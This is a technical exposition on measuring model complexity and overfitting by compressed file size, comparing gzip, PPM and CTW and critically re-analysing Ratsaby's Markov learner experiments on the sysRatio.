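A long compressed file may therefore mean that x has no pattern, or that it has a pattern the compressor cannot use. The output of a pseudo-random number generator is an extreme example of the second case, but compressors can miss much simpler patterns too. Suppose a file consists of 40,000 random bytes followed by an exact copy of them. K is about half the file's length, but gzip cannot shorten the file, because the matching bytes are 40,000 bytes back and its window reaches only 32,768. A PPM program with contexts of four or five bytes would already have seen nearly every context in the second half and would give the right byte a probability of 1/2, so the second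 half would take about 5,000 bytes instead of 40,000.

If model A's file compresses to 50 KB and model B's to 80 KB, the Kolmogorov complexity K is at most about 50 KB for A's file and about 80 KB for B's. B is not necessarily more complex than A, because its file may contain a pattern that the compressor missed.

Compressed sizes can still be informative for some kinds of string. Vitányi expects K to be not much smaller than the compressed size for natural data, assuming that such data mostly contain regularities that a good compressor finds. Aaronson takes a similar view in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, and cites the use of gzip sizes to measure how similar two DNA sequences are. This assumption isn't needed if the source belongs to a known class, such as Markov sources. For that case, Vitányi cites 2014 work by Peter Bloem and colleagues, who construct a computable estimate of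 K whose chance of being off by more than k bits falls exponentially with k. Nobody has a comparable model of the source of trained neural networks' weights.

### How fast the size approaches the entropy

Lempel-Ziv codes are universal, which means that as a string from any stationary, ergodic source grows, its compressed size per character approaches the source's entropy rate. The compressor does not need to know the source. The entropy rate is the average entropy of a character given all the characters before it. A source is stationary if its probabilities do not change over time, and ergodic if the frequencies in one long string match those probabilities.

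The guarantee needs a window that grows without limit, but gzip's window has a fixed maximum size. gzip also limits the length of each copy. In a file of a million zeros, each copy covers at most 258 bytes and takes at least two bits, so gzip needs nearly 1,000 bytes for a string that a program of a few dozen characters could print. Wu (2026) notes in *Lempel–Ziv Parsing with Match-Length-Dependent Windows* that no rate of convergence holds for all stationary ergodic sources at once. Universality alone therefore doesn't imply that the compressed size per symbol is close to the entropy rate, however long the file is.

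Lempel-Ziv codes converge slowly to the entropy even on simple sources. For fair coin tosses saved as text, with 32,768 earlier tosses to search, the longest match is typically about 15 characters, because there are 2^15 strings of that length. Pointing to one of 32,768 positions takes about 15 bits, so the distance alone takes as many bits as the tosses it replaces. The match length takes perhaps three more bits, for a total of about 18 bits for 15 tosses, or 1.2 bits per toss, when the entropy is 1 bit per toss.

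Doubling the window makes the typical match one character longer and the distance one bit longer, so the three extra bits are spread over 16 tosses instead of 15. Halving the excess would take matches of 30 characters and a window of about a billion characters. In *Measuring complexity with zippers*, Baronchelli, Caglioti and Loreto compressed strings of random decimal digits and found a similar excess. At about 8 million digits, the compressed size was still 18% above the entropy.

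A context model converges faster because it estimates the probabilities that define a Markov source. In a string of 1,000 bits, each of the eight contexts of the order-3 source occurs about 125 times, and every occurrence improves the estimate of one probability. Begleiter and colleagues cite Rissanen's result that the excess of any universal code is at least about ½ log2 n bits per parameter, the same amount that appeared in the two-part code. For eight parameters and a million characters, that is 0.00008 bits per character. The corresponding guarantee for LZ78, a relative of LZ77 from 1978, is an excess of at most 1/ln n, or 0.07 bits per character.

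Gao, Kontoyiannis and Bienenstock (2008), in *Estimating the Entropy of Binary Time Series*, compared the two approaches on simulated binary data. They did not run gzip or PPM. They used estimators based on the lengths of Lempel-Ziv matches, and context-tree weighting (CTW), a compression method that averages the predictions of all context models up to a chosen depth. The figures are typical errors in the estimated entropy rate after a million characters, as percentages of the true value:

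| Source | Two Lempel-Ziv estimators | CTW |
|---|---|---|
| Independent characters | 14.5 and 10.0 | 0.5 |
| Markov, order 1 | 10.4 and 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Markov, order 2 | 5.3 and 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Markov, order 10 | 2.7 and 6.2 | 0.8 |

Most of the error was bias, a consistent deviation in one direction, so averaging over more strings would not remove it. CTW lost only on small samples from the order-10 source, probably because too few of that source's contexts had appeared often enough for it to estimate them.

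CTW also has a bound that is useful for short strings. For a source with eight contexts and a string of 1,000 characters, CTW's code is at most 65 bits longer than a code based on the source's true probabilities. The order-3 source in the previous section needs about 881 bits under its true probabilities, so CTW would need at most about 946 bits on average. This is less than the 1,000 bits of the raw string, so CTW would detect the pattern.

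PPM has no such guarantee, and Begleiter and colleagues report that no principle favors any one of its escape rules. In a context that has occurred n times and been followed by both characters, method C still reserves a probability of 2/(n + 2) for the escape, although a file of 0s and 1s never needs it. This wastes about 11 bits over 125 occurrences of one context, and about 90 bits over eight contexts. Together with the bits needed to learn the probabilities, this cancels nearly all of the 119 bits that the order-3 pattern saves, and the compressed string takes about 1,000 bits. At 10,000 characters, the same program's output would be only about 2% above the entropy. PPM therefore has a clear advantage over gzip on strings of several thousand characters, but not necessarily on strings of several hundred.

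gzip's excess does not make it useless for comparing files. Matches are longer when the entropy is lower, in proportion to 1/H. For the order-3 source they would average about 17 characters, which gives 1.06 bits per character against 1.2 for coin tosses. Both figures are about 20% too high, but gzip still puts the two sources in the right order. A random baseline, the compressed size of a random object of the same size and format, exposes the excess.

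The best compressor is not always the best measuring tool. Begleiter and colleagues found that PPM and a variant of CTW predicted English text, music and protein sequences better than four other algorithms, but a modified LZ78 was best at sorting proteins into classes.

### Choosing among the three

| | gzip | PPM | bzip2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | The last 32 KB | Counts from the whole file so far, until the program's memory is full | One block of up to 900 KB |
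| Overhead | 18 bytes, the file name, code tables | A header that varies by program; no code tables, but each new context costs bits | About 27 bytes, code tables |
| Pattern found | Exact repeats of three or more bytes; unequal byte frequencies | Characters that tend to follow a short context | Characters that tend to precede the same text, at any length |
| Good file sizes | A few KB and up, if repeats are close together | A few KB up to what memory allows | Around 100 KB and up |
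| Bad file sizes | Below about 400 bytes; files with repeats more than 32 KB apart | Below about 1,000 characters for noisy binary strings | Below a few KB |

Choosing PPM's maximum order D takes as much care as choosing the order of a Markov model. With D = 2, PPM would miss the order-3 pattern entirely, as an order-2 Markov model does. With D = 10 and a string of 1,000 characters, it would often base its predictions on a single earlier observation, like the order-10 Markov model fitted to 1,000 coin tosses. PPM would then overfit the file, and the compressed size would rise for reasons unrelated to the model that produced the file.

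## Choosing what to compress and how to write it down

The file to compress can contain the training data, the model's outputs on a fixed list of inputs, the model's mistakes, or the trained model itself, saved as a rule table, program text or weights. Depending on this choice, the compressed size measures either the learner or the task.

| Object | What its compressed size reflects | Learner or task? | Main weakness |
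|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Patterns and noise in the data | Task. The size is the same for every learner | Noise counts as complexity |
| Outputs on a fixed list of inputs | The function the learner arrived at | Learner | Depends on the order of the list |
| Mistakes | How often the learner is wrong, and how regularly | Both | A higher error rate alone makes the file longer |
| The model | The learner's description in one format | Learner | The format can take more space than the content |

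Even a compressed size that measures the learner needs a baseline, because a learner that has mastered a complicated task produces complicated outputs. A large size indicates overfitting only if it is larger than the task requires.

### The training data

Compressing the training data involves no learner, so the result cannot reveal overfitting by itself. It can show how much pattern there is to learn. Neri Merhav, Michael Gutman and Jacob Ziv used it this way in 1989 to estimate the order of a Markov source. Debowski (2020), in *On a Class of Markov Order Estimators*, restates their rule:

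- Fit a Markov model of each order k to the string and calculate its training loss per symbol.
- Compress the same string with a Lempel-Ziv code and divide the compressed length by the number of symbols.
- Choose the smallest order whose training loss is no larger than the compressed length per symbol plus a fixed margin λ.

Training loss alone does not show where to stop increasing the order, so the rule compares it with the Lempel-Ziv length, which approaches the source's entropy rate without assuming any order. If the order is too low, the training loss stays above the entropy rate however long the string is, and the rule rejects that order once the Lempel-Ziv length is close enough to the entropy rate.

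With a fixed margin, the rule underestimates the order if the last step up to the true order saves less than λ bits per symbol, even on an infinitely long string. Debowski replaces the margin with 2 log2(n + 1) + 0.7 bits for the whole string, the number of bits needed to state its length n. This is about 21 bits for 1,000 symbols and 27 for 10,000. The margin per symbol shrinks to zero as n grows, and Debowski proves that the estimate eventually settles on the true order. The proof needs no upper limit on the candidate orders and works for any universal code, including a suitable form of PPM. It also covers fair coin tosses, on which the Bayesian code of Csiszár and Shields fails.

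Boris Ryabko, Jaakko Astola and Mikhail Malyutov turned the same comparison into a statistical test. It rejects order M if the compressed string is shorter than the order-M model's code by more than log2(1/α) bits, where α is the accepted false alarm rate. For α = 1%, that is 6.6 bits. The test works because a code chosen in advance can be at least b bits shorter than a code based on the true probabilities for at most a fraction 2^−b of strings.

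Debowski's rule depends heavily on the compressor, as the order-3 source from earlier shows. In that source, each bit differs from the one three places back with probability 0.7. At 1,000 symbols, PPM with a maximum order of 3 needs about 1,000 bits and a model of order 0 has a training loss of about 999, so the rule selects order 0 and misses the pattern. At 10,000 symbols, PPM needs about 8,990 bits, so the limit is about 9,020. Order 2 has a loss of nearly 10,000 and order 3 has about 8,810, so the rule selects order 3. With gzip, the rule would never find the pattern, because gzip needs about 1.06 bits per symbol for this source even on long strings, while order 0 needs only 1. Debowski's proof does not apply to gzip, which is not a universal code.

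The compressed size of the data can also serve as a rough lower limit for training loss. An order-10 model fitted to the same 10,000 symbols would encode them in about 8,100 bits, 900 fewer than PPM. That is suspicious because the 8,100 bits don't include the 1,024 probabilities the model has to store. But a loss below the compressor's doesn't prove overfitting, since a model that used the true rule would need about 8,810 bits and would also beat PPM.

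### Compressibility of whole datasets

Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) used compressed size to compare whole datasets in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, a study of which kinds of images make it hardest to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. They scaled the images in 19 collections to 32 × 32 pixels, joined each collection into one PNG file, and divided the file's size by the size of the raw pixels. The ratio ranged from 0.16 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 0.75 for photographs of food and for drawings of anime faces.

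Detection was easiest in the middle of this range. Six detectors averaged 76% accuracy on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures with a ratio of 0.40. They reached 99% on skin lesion images, which had a ratio of 0.54, and 85% on the food photographs. Aczel and colleagues explain that the image generator copied simple collections almost perfectly, and that the variety in the most complex ones hid its errors.

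They repeated the measurement with zip, bzip2, zstd (a newer relative of gzip) and the compressed format of the Python library NumPy. The rankings of the 19 collections agreed closely, with Spearman correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95, where 1 means the same order. Individual pairs could still swap places. For example, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) had a lower ratio than microscope images of blood cells under PNG, 0.53 against 0.62, but a higher one under zstd, 0.95 against 0.80. PNG first replaces each pixel with its difference from neighbouring pixels, which suits smooth photographs. zstd looks for exact repeats of bytes, which are rare in photographs.

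Aczel and colleagues point out that a collection of random noise would score as highly complex, although it contains no pattern for a model to learn. This limits what a dataset's compressed size can show about overfitting, since an overfitted model has learned noise.

In *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, Pandey (2024) generated sentences from six artificial grammars of increasing complexity and compressed each token sequence separately with gzip. The median ratio of compressed to original size rose from 0.11 for a grammar with 3 categories and 20 words to 0.61 for one with 100 categories and 2,000 words. Real program code compressed better than real prose. Pandey then trained language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on each dataset and found that they took longer to converge when the data were harder to compress.

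Pandey also concluded that when data compress poorly, more of a training budget should go to data and less to model size. The evidence for this is weaker because it rests on fitting a formula that includes a constant for the lowest loss any model could reach. That constant cannot be negative, but four of the five fits Pandey lists gave a negative value, one of them −1,693.

### Outputs on a fixed list of inputs

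Compressing a model's outputs on a fixed list of inputs avoids the problem that many different weight files can represent the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units of a neural network changes the weight file but not the outputs. The inputs also don't need labels.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network that takes seven binary inputs and gives one binary output. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so listing the output for each of them in numerical order describes the function completely in 128 bits. They measured the complexity of this string with a formula based on Lempel and Ziv's 1976 algorithm, which cuts a string into words, each the shortest that has not already appeared:

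C = log2(n) × (words read forwards + words read backwards) / 2

Here n is the length of the string, and a string of all 0s or all 1s has C = log2(n), which is 7 for 128 bits. The function "repeat the last input bit" gives 010101…, which splits into three words (0, 1 and a long remainder) whether read forward or backward, so C is 21. Counting the 0s and 1s would not detect this pattern, because half of the bits are 1s, as in a random string.

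The order in which the inputs are listed matters as much as the formula. If we shuffled the 128 inputs, the function "repeat the last input bit" would give 64 zeros and 64 ones in an arbitrary order. There are about 2^124 such arrangements, and almost all have no short description, so the string would look random even though the function is as simple as before. Valle Pérez and colleagues warn that the string depends on the listing order, which is not a property of the function, but report that the effect is negligible for simple orders such as theirs.

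A neural network given random weights many millions of times computed simple functions far more often than complex ones. This held under other measures of complexity, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function. The measures correlated with one another but differed in which regularities they detected.

These results concern untrained networks, but Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) applied the same measure to trained ones in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until there were no training errors, then tested them on the other 64. One group started from weights with a standard deviation of 1 and the other from weights with a standard deviation of 8. The larger value weakens a network's preference for simple functions. Each group had 1,000 random starts for each target function.

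Both groups had zero training error, but their output strings differed in complexity. The networks with small initial weights usually found a function simpler than the target, while those with large initial weights usually found one more complex than the target and made clearly more test errors when the target was simple. The training labels fixed half of each string, so the difference came entirely from the 64 bits that the networks had to guess.

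Mingard and colleagues also discarded every solution above a chosen complexity limit. When the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the training data. Test error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. As the limit rose further, test error rose in proportion to it for a learner that picked at random among the functions that fit, but hardly changed for networks with small initial weights, because they rarely learned complex functions.

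This is good evidence that output complexity can track overfitting when one can list every input and knows the complexity of the target. Neither is true of most real tasks. A photograph classifier has no complete list of inputs, and its test images have no natural order. Suppose 10,000 test images come in random order from ten equally common classes. The labels from a perfect classifier and from one that guesses would both take about 3.3 bits each, or 4,150 bytes in total. For images, Mingard and colleagues instead measured the share of inputs that have a differently classified input close by. Another option is to record only whether each answer is wrong, as in the Markov learner experiments in the next section.

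Wadhwa, Bhowmick and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks*, used output strings to choose among designs before training. They recorded the outputs of small transformers, some with simulated quantum parts, on all 32 five-bit inputs for 100,000 random settings of the weights. The ten designs with the strongest preference for simple strings later reached about 47% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and the ten with the weakest preference reached about 45%. Training and test accuracy were within half a percentage point of each other in both groups, so none of these models overfitted. The experiment therefore shows which designs learn better, but not whether the measure can detect overfitting.

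### Memorized text

A text's compressed size can also serve as a baseline for a language model's loss on that text. A low loss may mean that the model saw the text in training, or only that the text is easy to predict. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who were looking for memorized training data, proposed dividing the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib, a library that uses the same DEFLATE method as gzip. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this reason for the division. A page that repeats one sentence and a memorized list of serial numbers may both have a low loss. zlib shrinks the page to almost nothing but hardly shrinks the list, so the list has a much lower ratio and is the more likely case of memorization.

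*Gotcha! This Model Uses My Code!* (2023) describes the ratio as the model's average loss per token (the logarithm of its perplexity) divided by the total number of bits in the compressed text. If a text is twice as long but equally predictable and compressible, its ratio is half as large, so long texts look more memorized than short ones. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the language model OLMo 2, removes this effect by dividing the summed loss by the compressed length.

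Later tests of the ratio have been discouraging. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) used it to rank continuations generated by the language model GPT-Neo and found "only a marginal improvement". *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested whether it could separate texts used in fine-tuning from other texts. The ratio scored between 0.48 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The loss alone did no better, so it carried little signal for the zlib size to improve.

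The ratio describes a single text, so it does not measure overfitting, which is about average performance on new data. A language model can memorize some passages word for word and still predict new text better than a smaller model would.

### The model itself

A saved model is the most direct object to compress and the one most affected by its format. A rule table, such as a Markov model's prediction for each context, is the easiest to handle because the contexts have a natural order and each entry is one bit. Program text, such as a decision tree printed as nested if-statements, also contains indentation and variable names, which compress well but still take up space unrelated to the tree's complexity. Weights are the hardest because, as Morris and colleagues' experiment suggested, most digits in a weight file matter little.

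### A change of format alone

The storage format can change the ratio a lot even when the images are identical. Aczel and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.16 for MNIST stored as one large PNG file, 0.27 for a folder of separate PNG files, and 0.37 for the same folder after zipping.

A raw image of 32 × 32 grey pixels takes 1,024 bytes, so the three ratios correspond to about 170, 280 and 380 bytes per image. Each PNG file needs at least 57 bytes of markers, as well as its own code tables. A zip archive adds 76 bytes per file, plus two copies of the file's name. Zip can't shorten the PNG files much, because they are already compressed.

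The extra bytes can reverse a comparison. OCTMNIST, a set of grey retinal scans, has a ratio of 0.50 as one PNG file, lower than the 0.53 for the colour photographs of house numbers. As zipped folders, the scans have a ratio of 0.72 and the photographs 0.59. Both collections gain roughly 200 bytes per image, but this raises the photographs' ratio only a third as much because a raw colour image takes 3,072 bytes.

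### A procedure

The remedy for these problems is to settle the details of the measurement before looking at any results. A comparison of several models could follow these steps:

1. Fix the serialization. Write down the order of the inputs or parameters, the number of digits, and whether everything goes into one file. Use the same file name each time, or tell gzip to leave it out with the option -n.
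2. Create random objects of the same size and format, and compress them in the same way.
3. Compress each model's object and record its length in bytes, its uncompressed length, and its length relative to the random baseline.
4. Repeat with several random seeds for training and with at least two compressors of different kinds, such as gzip and PPM.

One has to choose the format before measuring any file sizes, just as one has to choose the code in MDL before seeing the data. Otherwise one could try many formats and keep the one that gives the expected curve.

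The random baseline corrects for a compressor's inefficiency. Gzip uses 1.06 bits per symbol for the order-3 source and 1.2 for coin tosses, and the ratio of the two, 0.88, matches the source's entropy. The match is close because gzip exceeds the entropy by about the same proportion for both strings, which may not be true of other files.

Two kinds of random object are useful. One is completely random, like coin tosses in the same text format. The other is a shuffled copy of the object, with the same number of each symbol in a random order. An ideal compressor would need as many bits for a shuffled copy of the earlier string of 10,000 lopsided tosses as for the original, so the whole saving comes from the shortage of 1s, not from their order. For a complicated object, compressing several hundred shuffled copies also shows how much the compressed size varies by chance.

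A compression ratio should be reported with the absolute compressed length, because the uncompressed length changes with model order. A Markov rule table has 256 entries at order 8 and 1,024 at order 10. If both tables contain only noise, both have a ratio near 1, even though the second is four times as long. The ratio can also fall when the rule stays the same. The best prediction for the order-3 source is the opposite of the bit three places back, so a table with its contexts in numerical order is 11110000 repeated. The pattern appears 32 times at order 8 and 128 times at order 10. The compressed length hardly grows, so the ratio drops to roughly a quarter of its order-8 value.

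Repeating over seeds guards against judging a learner by one lucky or unlucky run. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, networks with the same design and training data reached zero training error with many different functions, of different complexities. Repeating over compressors reveals results that depend on one program's strengths, as with the house numbers and the blood cells. If gzip and PPM rank two models differently, the comparison is inconclusive. Agreement makes the ranking more credible, although both programs could still miss the same pattern.

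## Following model order with gzip and PPM: the Markov learner experiments

Testing whether compressed size follows model order requires a task whose correct order is known. In *Learning, Complexity and Information Density*, Ratsaby used sources in which each bit differs from the bit k* places back with probability 0.7. Such a source has order k*, and the lowest error rate any predictor can reach on it is 0.3. That paper used only gzip. Ratsaby's *Random scattering of bits by prediction* (2009) added PPM and a longer analysis of the learner's mistakes.

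The question behind both papers came from physics. Ratsaby had proposed that a complicated solid structure disturbs the random forces acting on it more than a simple one does, and wanted to know whether a learner's complexity likewise shows in its mistakes. The experiments record everything needed to judge how well compressed size works for choosing a model order, although they were not designed for that purpose.

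### The set-up

Each run had the same steps:

- The source, of order 3, 4, 5 or 6, produces m training bits. The learner has a Markov model of order k and counts how often a 1 followed each of the 2^k contexts.
- For each context, the learner predicts 1 if a 1 followed it more than half the time, and 0 otherwise. It writes these 2^k predictions, its decision rule, to a file.
- The source produces 1,000 new bits, and the learner predicts each of them. A second file records a 1 for every mistake and a 0 for every correct prediction, but only for the times when the learner predicted 0.
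- gzip or PPM compresses both files.

The learner's order ran from 1 to 10 and the training length from 100 to 10,000 in steps of 100. Ten runs for each combination gave 10,000 runs in total.

The mistake file leaves out the 1-predictions to fit the physical analogy, in which the learner's rule selects some of the test bits as a solid deflects some particles of a beam. When the learner predicts 0, it makes a mistake exactly when the next bit is 1, so the file consists of the test bits for which it predicted 0.

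Ratsaby took three measurements from the files. The first, the sysRatio, is the compressed length of the decision rule divided by its uncompressed length. The second is the compressed length of the mistake sequence. The third, the divergence, compares how often each of the 16 possible four-bit words occurs in the mistake sequence with how often it would occur if mistakes happened independently at the same rate. A divergence of zero means the mistakes show no pattern over four bits.

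### Test error and sysRatio

The test error matched theory. For a source of order 3, Ratsaby found an average error of 0.5, no better than guessing, for learners of order 1 and 2. The error dropped to nearly 0.3 at order 3, then both the error and its spread between runs rose as the order increased. Ratsaby attributes the rise in error to overfitting. For a source of order 5, the error of learners below order 5 stayed close to 0.5 however many training bits they had. Above order 5, it approached 0.3 as the training data grew.

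The average sysRatio, by contrast, fell at every step from order 1 to order 10, whether the model was underfitting, at the right order or overfitting. PPM gave lower values than gzip throughout. Near k*, the PPM curve stopped getting steeper and began to level off. Ratsaby saw this inflection for sources of order 3, 5 and 7, although the order-7 curve had two inflection points and only one was at 7.

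Ratsaby concludes that good learners have a low sysRatio and bad learners a high one, and calls the sysRatio a proper measure of a decision rule's complexity. *On the sysRatio and its critical point* (2011) describes a threshold, corresponding to k*, above which the learner is too simple to predict well. This is correct for underfitting, but underfitting is already visible in the test error, which jumps from 0.3 to 0.5. An order-10 learner that has fitted noise has a lower sysRatio than one of the right order, so anyone who chose the model with the lowest sysRatio would always choose the largest.

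### How much of the fall is format

Ratsaby explains the fall through the entropy of the rule. Below k*, a 0 and a 1 are equally likely after every context, so each entry in the rule is effectively a coin toss and takes one bit to encode. From k* on, the data make the correct entry more likely, so each entry takes less than one bit and the compressed length grows more slowly than the uncompressed length.

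This explains why the ratio falls from order k* onwards, but not why it also falls at lower orders. If every entry takes one bit, the compressed and uncompressed lengths both double with each extra order and their ratio stays the same. The fall at lower orders must have another cause, most likely the fixed overhead of the compressed file.

Ratsaby does not describe how the file stores its entries. But the paper reports that the gzip ratio drops below 1 at around k = 4, when the uncompressed length passes 16. A learner of order 4 has 16 entries, so each entry probably takes one byte. On that assumption one can calculate what the ratio would be for a learner that has learned nothing, whose rule is a string of 2^k coin tosses. An ideal code needs one bit per entry, and gzip's header and trailer add 18 bytes:

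| Order k | Uncompressed (bytes) | Entries, ideally coded (bytes) | With 18 bytes of overhead | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 128 | 16 | 34 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 128 | 146 | 0.14 |

These ratios are calculated rather than taken from Ratsaby's measurements. They fall by a factor of nine between order 4 and order 10 for rules that are equally random, so much of the fall in sysRatio probably comes from the file format rather than the learner. Storing the file's name would raise the ratio further at small orders.

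Real gzip output shows the same effect. *Complexity, Entropy and the Physics of gzip* (2003) reports compressed sizes for text files of pseudo-random 0s and 1s, the format that Ratsaby's rule files probably had. Files of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 characters compressed to 44, 77, 243 and 1,693 bytes, so the compression ratio fell from 4.4 to 0.77, 0.24 and 0.17. No learner was involved, and the files differed only in length.

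The inflection under PPM is harder to dismiss. A fixed overhead spread over more and more random entries gives a curve that falls by less at each step and has no inflection. An inflection near k* therefore suggests that PPM detected the change from random entries to regular ones. It would still be difficult to use, because the curve for the order-7 source had a second inflection, and without knowing k* one could not tell which inflection was near it. The inflection also marks the order at which underfitting ends, and the curve has no comparable sign of where overfitting starts.

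### What the mistakes reveal

The compressed mistake sequences averaged 129 (apparently in bytes) with gzip and 109 with PPM. Ratsaby compared the gzip lengths with a formula for the complexity of a string of n bits in which a share p are 1s:

n × H(p) + ½ log2 n

H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands 1 with probability p. The correlation between the compressed length and the formula was 0.925 across all learners.

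Ratsaby takes this as evidence that the formula is a good estimate. It also means that counting gives most of the information in the compressed length. The formula uses only the number of 0-predictions and the share of them that were wrong, and the correlation implies that these account for about 86% of the variation in compressed length. Some of the rest is likely noise from the compressor.

For a source of order 5, Ratsaby also fitted curves relating the gzip length to the error rate on 0-predictions. At model order 6, the fitted length is about 125 bytes at an error rate of 0.3 and 133 bytes at 0.5, and the values at order 10 are almost the same. The file therefore grows by only about eight bytes, or 6%, between the best possible predictor and guessing. Counting mistakes separates these two cases far more clearly.

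The spread of the compressed lengths changed more than their average. The mistake sequences fell into two clusters, one with error rates below 0.38 and similar lengths, and the other with error rates above 0.45 and widely varying lengths. Ratsaby reads the wide spread as a sign that bad learners distort the randomness of the test sequence.

A simpler explanation is that the compressed lengths vary more for bad learners because their mistake sequences vary more in length before compression, which would happen even if the mistakes were perfectly random. Below k*, each entry in the rule is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a learner of order 1 has only two entries. A quarter of the time both are 0, so the learner predicts 0 for all 1,000 test bits and the mistake sequence is 1,000 entries long. Another quarter of the time both are 1 and the sequence is empty. At order 4, the number of 0-predictions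 is typically between 375 and 625. From k* on, half of the correct entries are 0s, so the sequence is close to 500 entries long in nearly every run.

Of the three measurements, Ratsaby detects overfitting only in the divergence. Plotted against the sysRatio, the average divergence is lowest at the value corresponding to k*. It rises steeply for learners of lower order and slightly for learners of higher order. The slight rise is plausible. At order k* and above, a perfect learner's mistakes come only from the source's noise, so they are independent and occur at a rate of 0.3. A learner with some wrong entries makes mistakes at a rate of 0.7 in the contexts those entries cover. Successive contexts share all but one of their bits, so unusual contexts tend to follow each other and the extra mistakes may cluster.

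However, the rise is a difference between averages over 1,000 runs at each order, and it is small compared with the spread between runs. Someone with a single trained model would have one noisy value and could not see the minimum. Anyone who can produce a mistake sequence on new data already has the error rate on that data, which is the quantity of interest.

The results fit the theory less well than Ratsaby suggests. *How random are a learner's mistakes?* (Ratsaby, 2009) proves a limit on how far the share of 1s in the mistake sequence can differ from the share of 1s in the source. The limit becomes looser as the order k grows, because a larger rule table allows more possible rules. Complex learners in the theorem are therefore those of high order, but in the experiments they are those with a high sysRatio, which have low order. *On complexity and randomness of Markov-chain prediction* (Ratsaby,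 2015) agrees with the theorem. It derives a limit on the same deviation and concludes that the mistakes can become less random as k grows, or as the gap between k and k* grows.

### The length of the rule itself

A calculation for the order-3 source shows that the absolute compressed length is a better measure than the sysRatio, which divides the compressed length by a length that doubles with each order.

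From order 3 on, the correct rule table is the repeated pattern 11110000 from the previous section, which needs very few bits at any order. gzip would need about 14 bytes plus its overhead at order 10, because a handful of copies cover all 1,024 entries. Any further length comes from entries that the learner got wrong because it saw too few examples. At order 10 with 10,000 training bits, the number of bits they add follows in four steps, if all contexts are equally frequent:

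1. Each of the 1,024 contexts occurs about ten times.
2. In half of the contexts the correct prediction is 1, and a 1 follows with probability 0.7. The learner predicts 1 only if it sees at least six 1s in ten, and the chance that it sees five or fewer is 15.0%. In the other half the correct prediction is 0, and the chance of six or more 1s is 4.7%. The two chances differ because the learner predicts 0 when the count is five to five.
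3. The rule therefore has about 77 wrong entries in the first half and 24 in the second, or 101 in total.
4. Recording whether an entry is wrong takes H(0.150) = 0.61 bits on average in the first half and H(0.047) = 0.27 in the second. Multiplying each by 512 entries gives 313 and 141 bits, for a total of roughly 450.

In the theorem's proof, Ratsaby bounds the number of rules that differ from the correct one in at most r of 2^k entries by (e × 2^k / r)^r. For r = 101 and k = 10, naming one of that many rules takes 483 bits, which is close to the direct calculation. But the proof's limit on the chance of a wrong entry is 45% here, while the actual average is 10%, so the theorem greatly overstates how random the learned rule could be.

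The contexts are not equally frequent in reality. A context of ten bits contains seven pairs of bits three places apart, and each pair differs with probability 0.7. A context in which all seven pairs differ occurs about 103 times in 10,000 bits, while one in which none differ occurs once in about four training samples. The rare contexts have many more wrong entries. Repeating the calculation with the actual frequencies, and treating the number of times each context occurs as a Poisson variable, gives these values for a source of order 3 and 10,000 training bits:

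| Order k | Wrong entries | Bits to state the rule, apart from the pattern | Test error | Calculated sysRatio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2 | 0.50 | 9.1 |
| 2 | – | 4 | 0.50 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 2 | 10 | 0.301 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 12 | 56 | 0.305 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 55 | 210 | 0.314 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 190 | 580 | 0.330 | 0.09 |

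(Below order 3 no entry is right or wrong, because both predictions are equally good. The last column allows 18 bytes of overhead and one byte for the pattern.)

The length of the rule and the test error both stay level from order 3 to order 6, where the learner has enough data to fill in every entry correctly, and both rise from order 7 on. The calculated sysRatio falls by a factor of about 27 between orders 3 and 9. It hardly changes between orders 9 and 10, although the number of wrong entries more than triples.

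A real compressor would give a rougher estimate. In the earlier 24-character example, altering one character added 21 bits to gzip's output, and each wrong entry here would interrupt a copy in the same way. At order 8, the 12 wrong entries would add about 30 bytes to the file, an easily visible increase. With 190 wrong entries, the copies would be so short that gzip would compress the rule little better than random data. The compressed length would still indicate overfitting at order 10, but not how severe it was.

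### Weaknesses of the absolute length

The absolute length cannot choose a model order by itself. The shortest rules in the table are those of orders 1 to 6, and they include the rules that predict no better than a coin toss. As in a two-part code, one has to add the bits needed to correct the rule's mistakes on the training data:

- A learner of order 2 is wrong on about half of the 10,000 training bits, and marking its mistakes takes about 10,000 bits.
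- A learner of order 3 is wrong on 30%, which takes about 8,810 bits.
- A learner of order 10 is wrong on about 28.8% if contexts are equally frequent, which takes about 8,660 bits. Its wrong entries add 450, for a total of 9,110.

Compared with order 3, the learner of order 10 saves 150 bits on the training data but needs 450 more for its rule, so the total correctly favours order 3 by 300 bits. The margin is smaller than it would be in the earlier calculation for Markov models because the rule file holds only a prediction for each context, not a probability. Orders 3 to 6 have nearly the same total, but this matters little because their test errors are the same.

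Too little training produces a more serious error. A learner of order 10 with 100 training bits has never seen most of the 1,024 contexts. Ratsaby's formula sets an entry to 1 only if the observed frequency of 1s is above one half, so an unseen context presumably gets a 0. About 42 entries would then be 1s. Listing which ones takes about 250 bits, less than half the 580 bits for the learner with 10,000 training bits. Yet the learner with 100 training bits has a test error of about 0.48, compared with 0.33 for the one with 10,000. Its file would be short because most entries default to 0, not because the data has a simple pattern.

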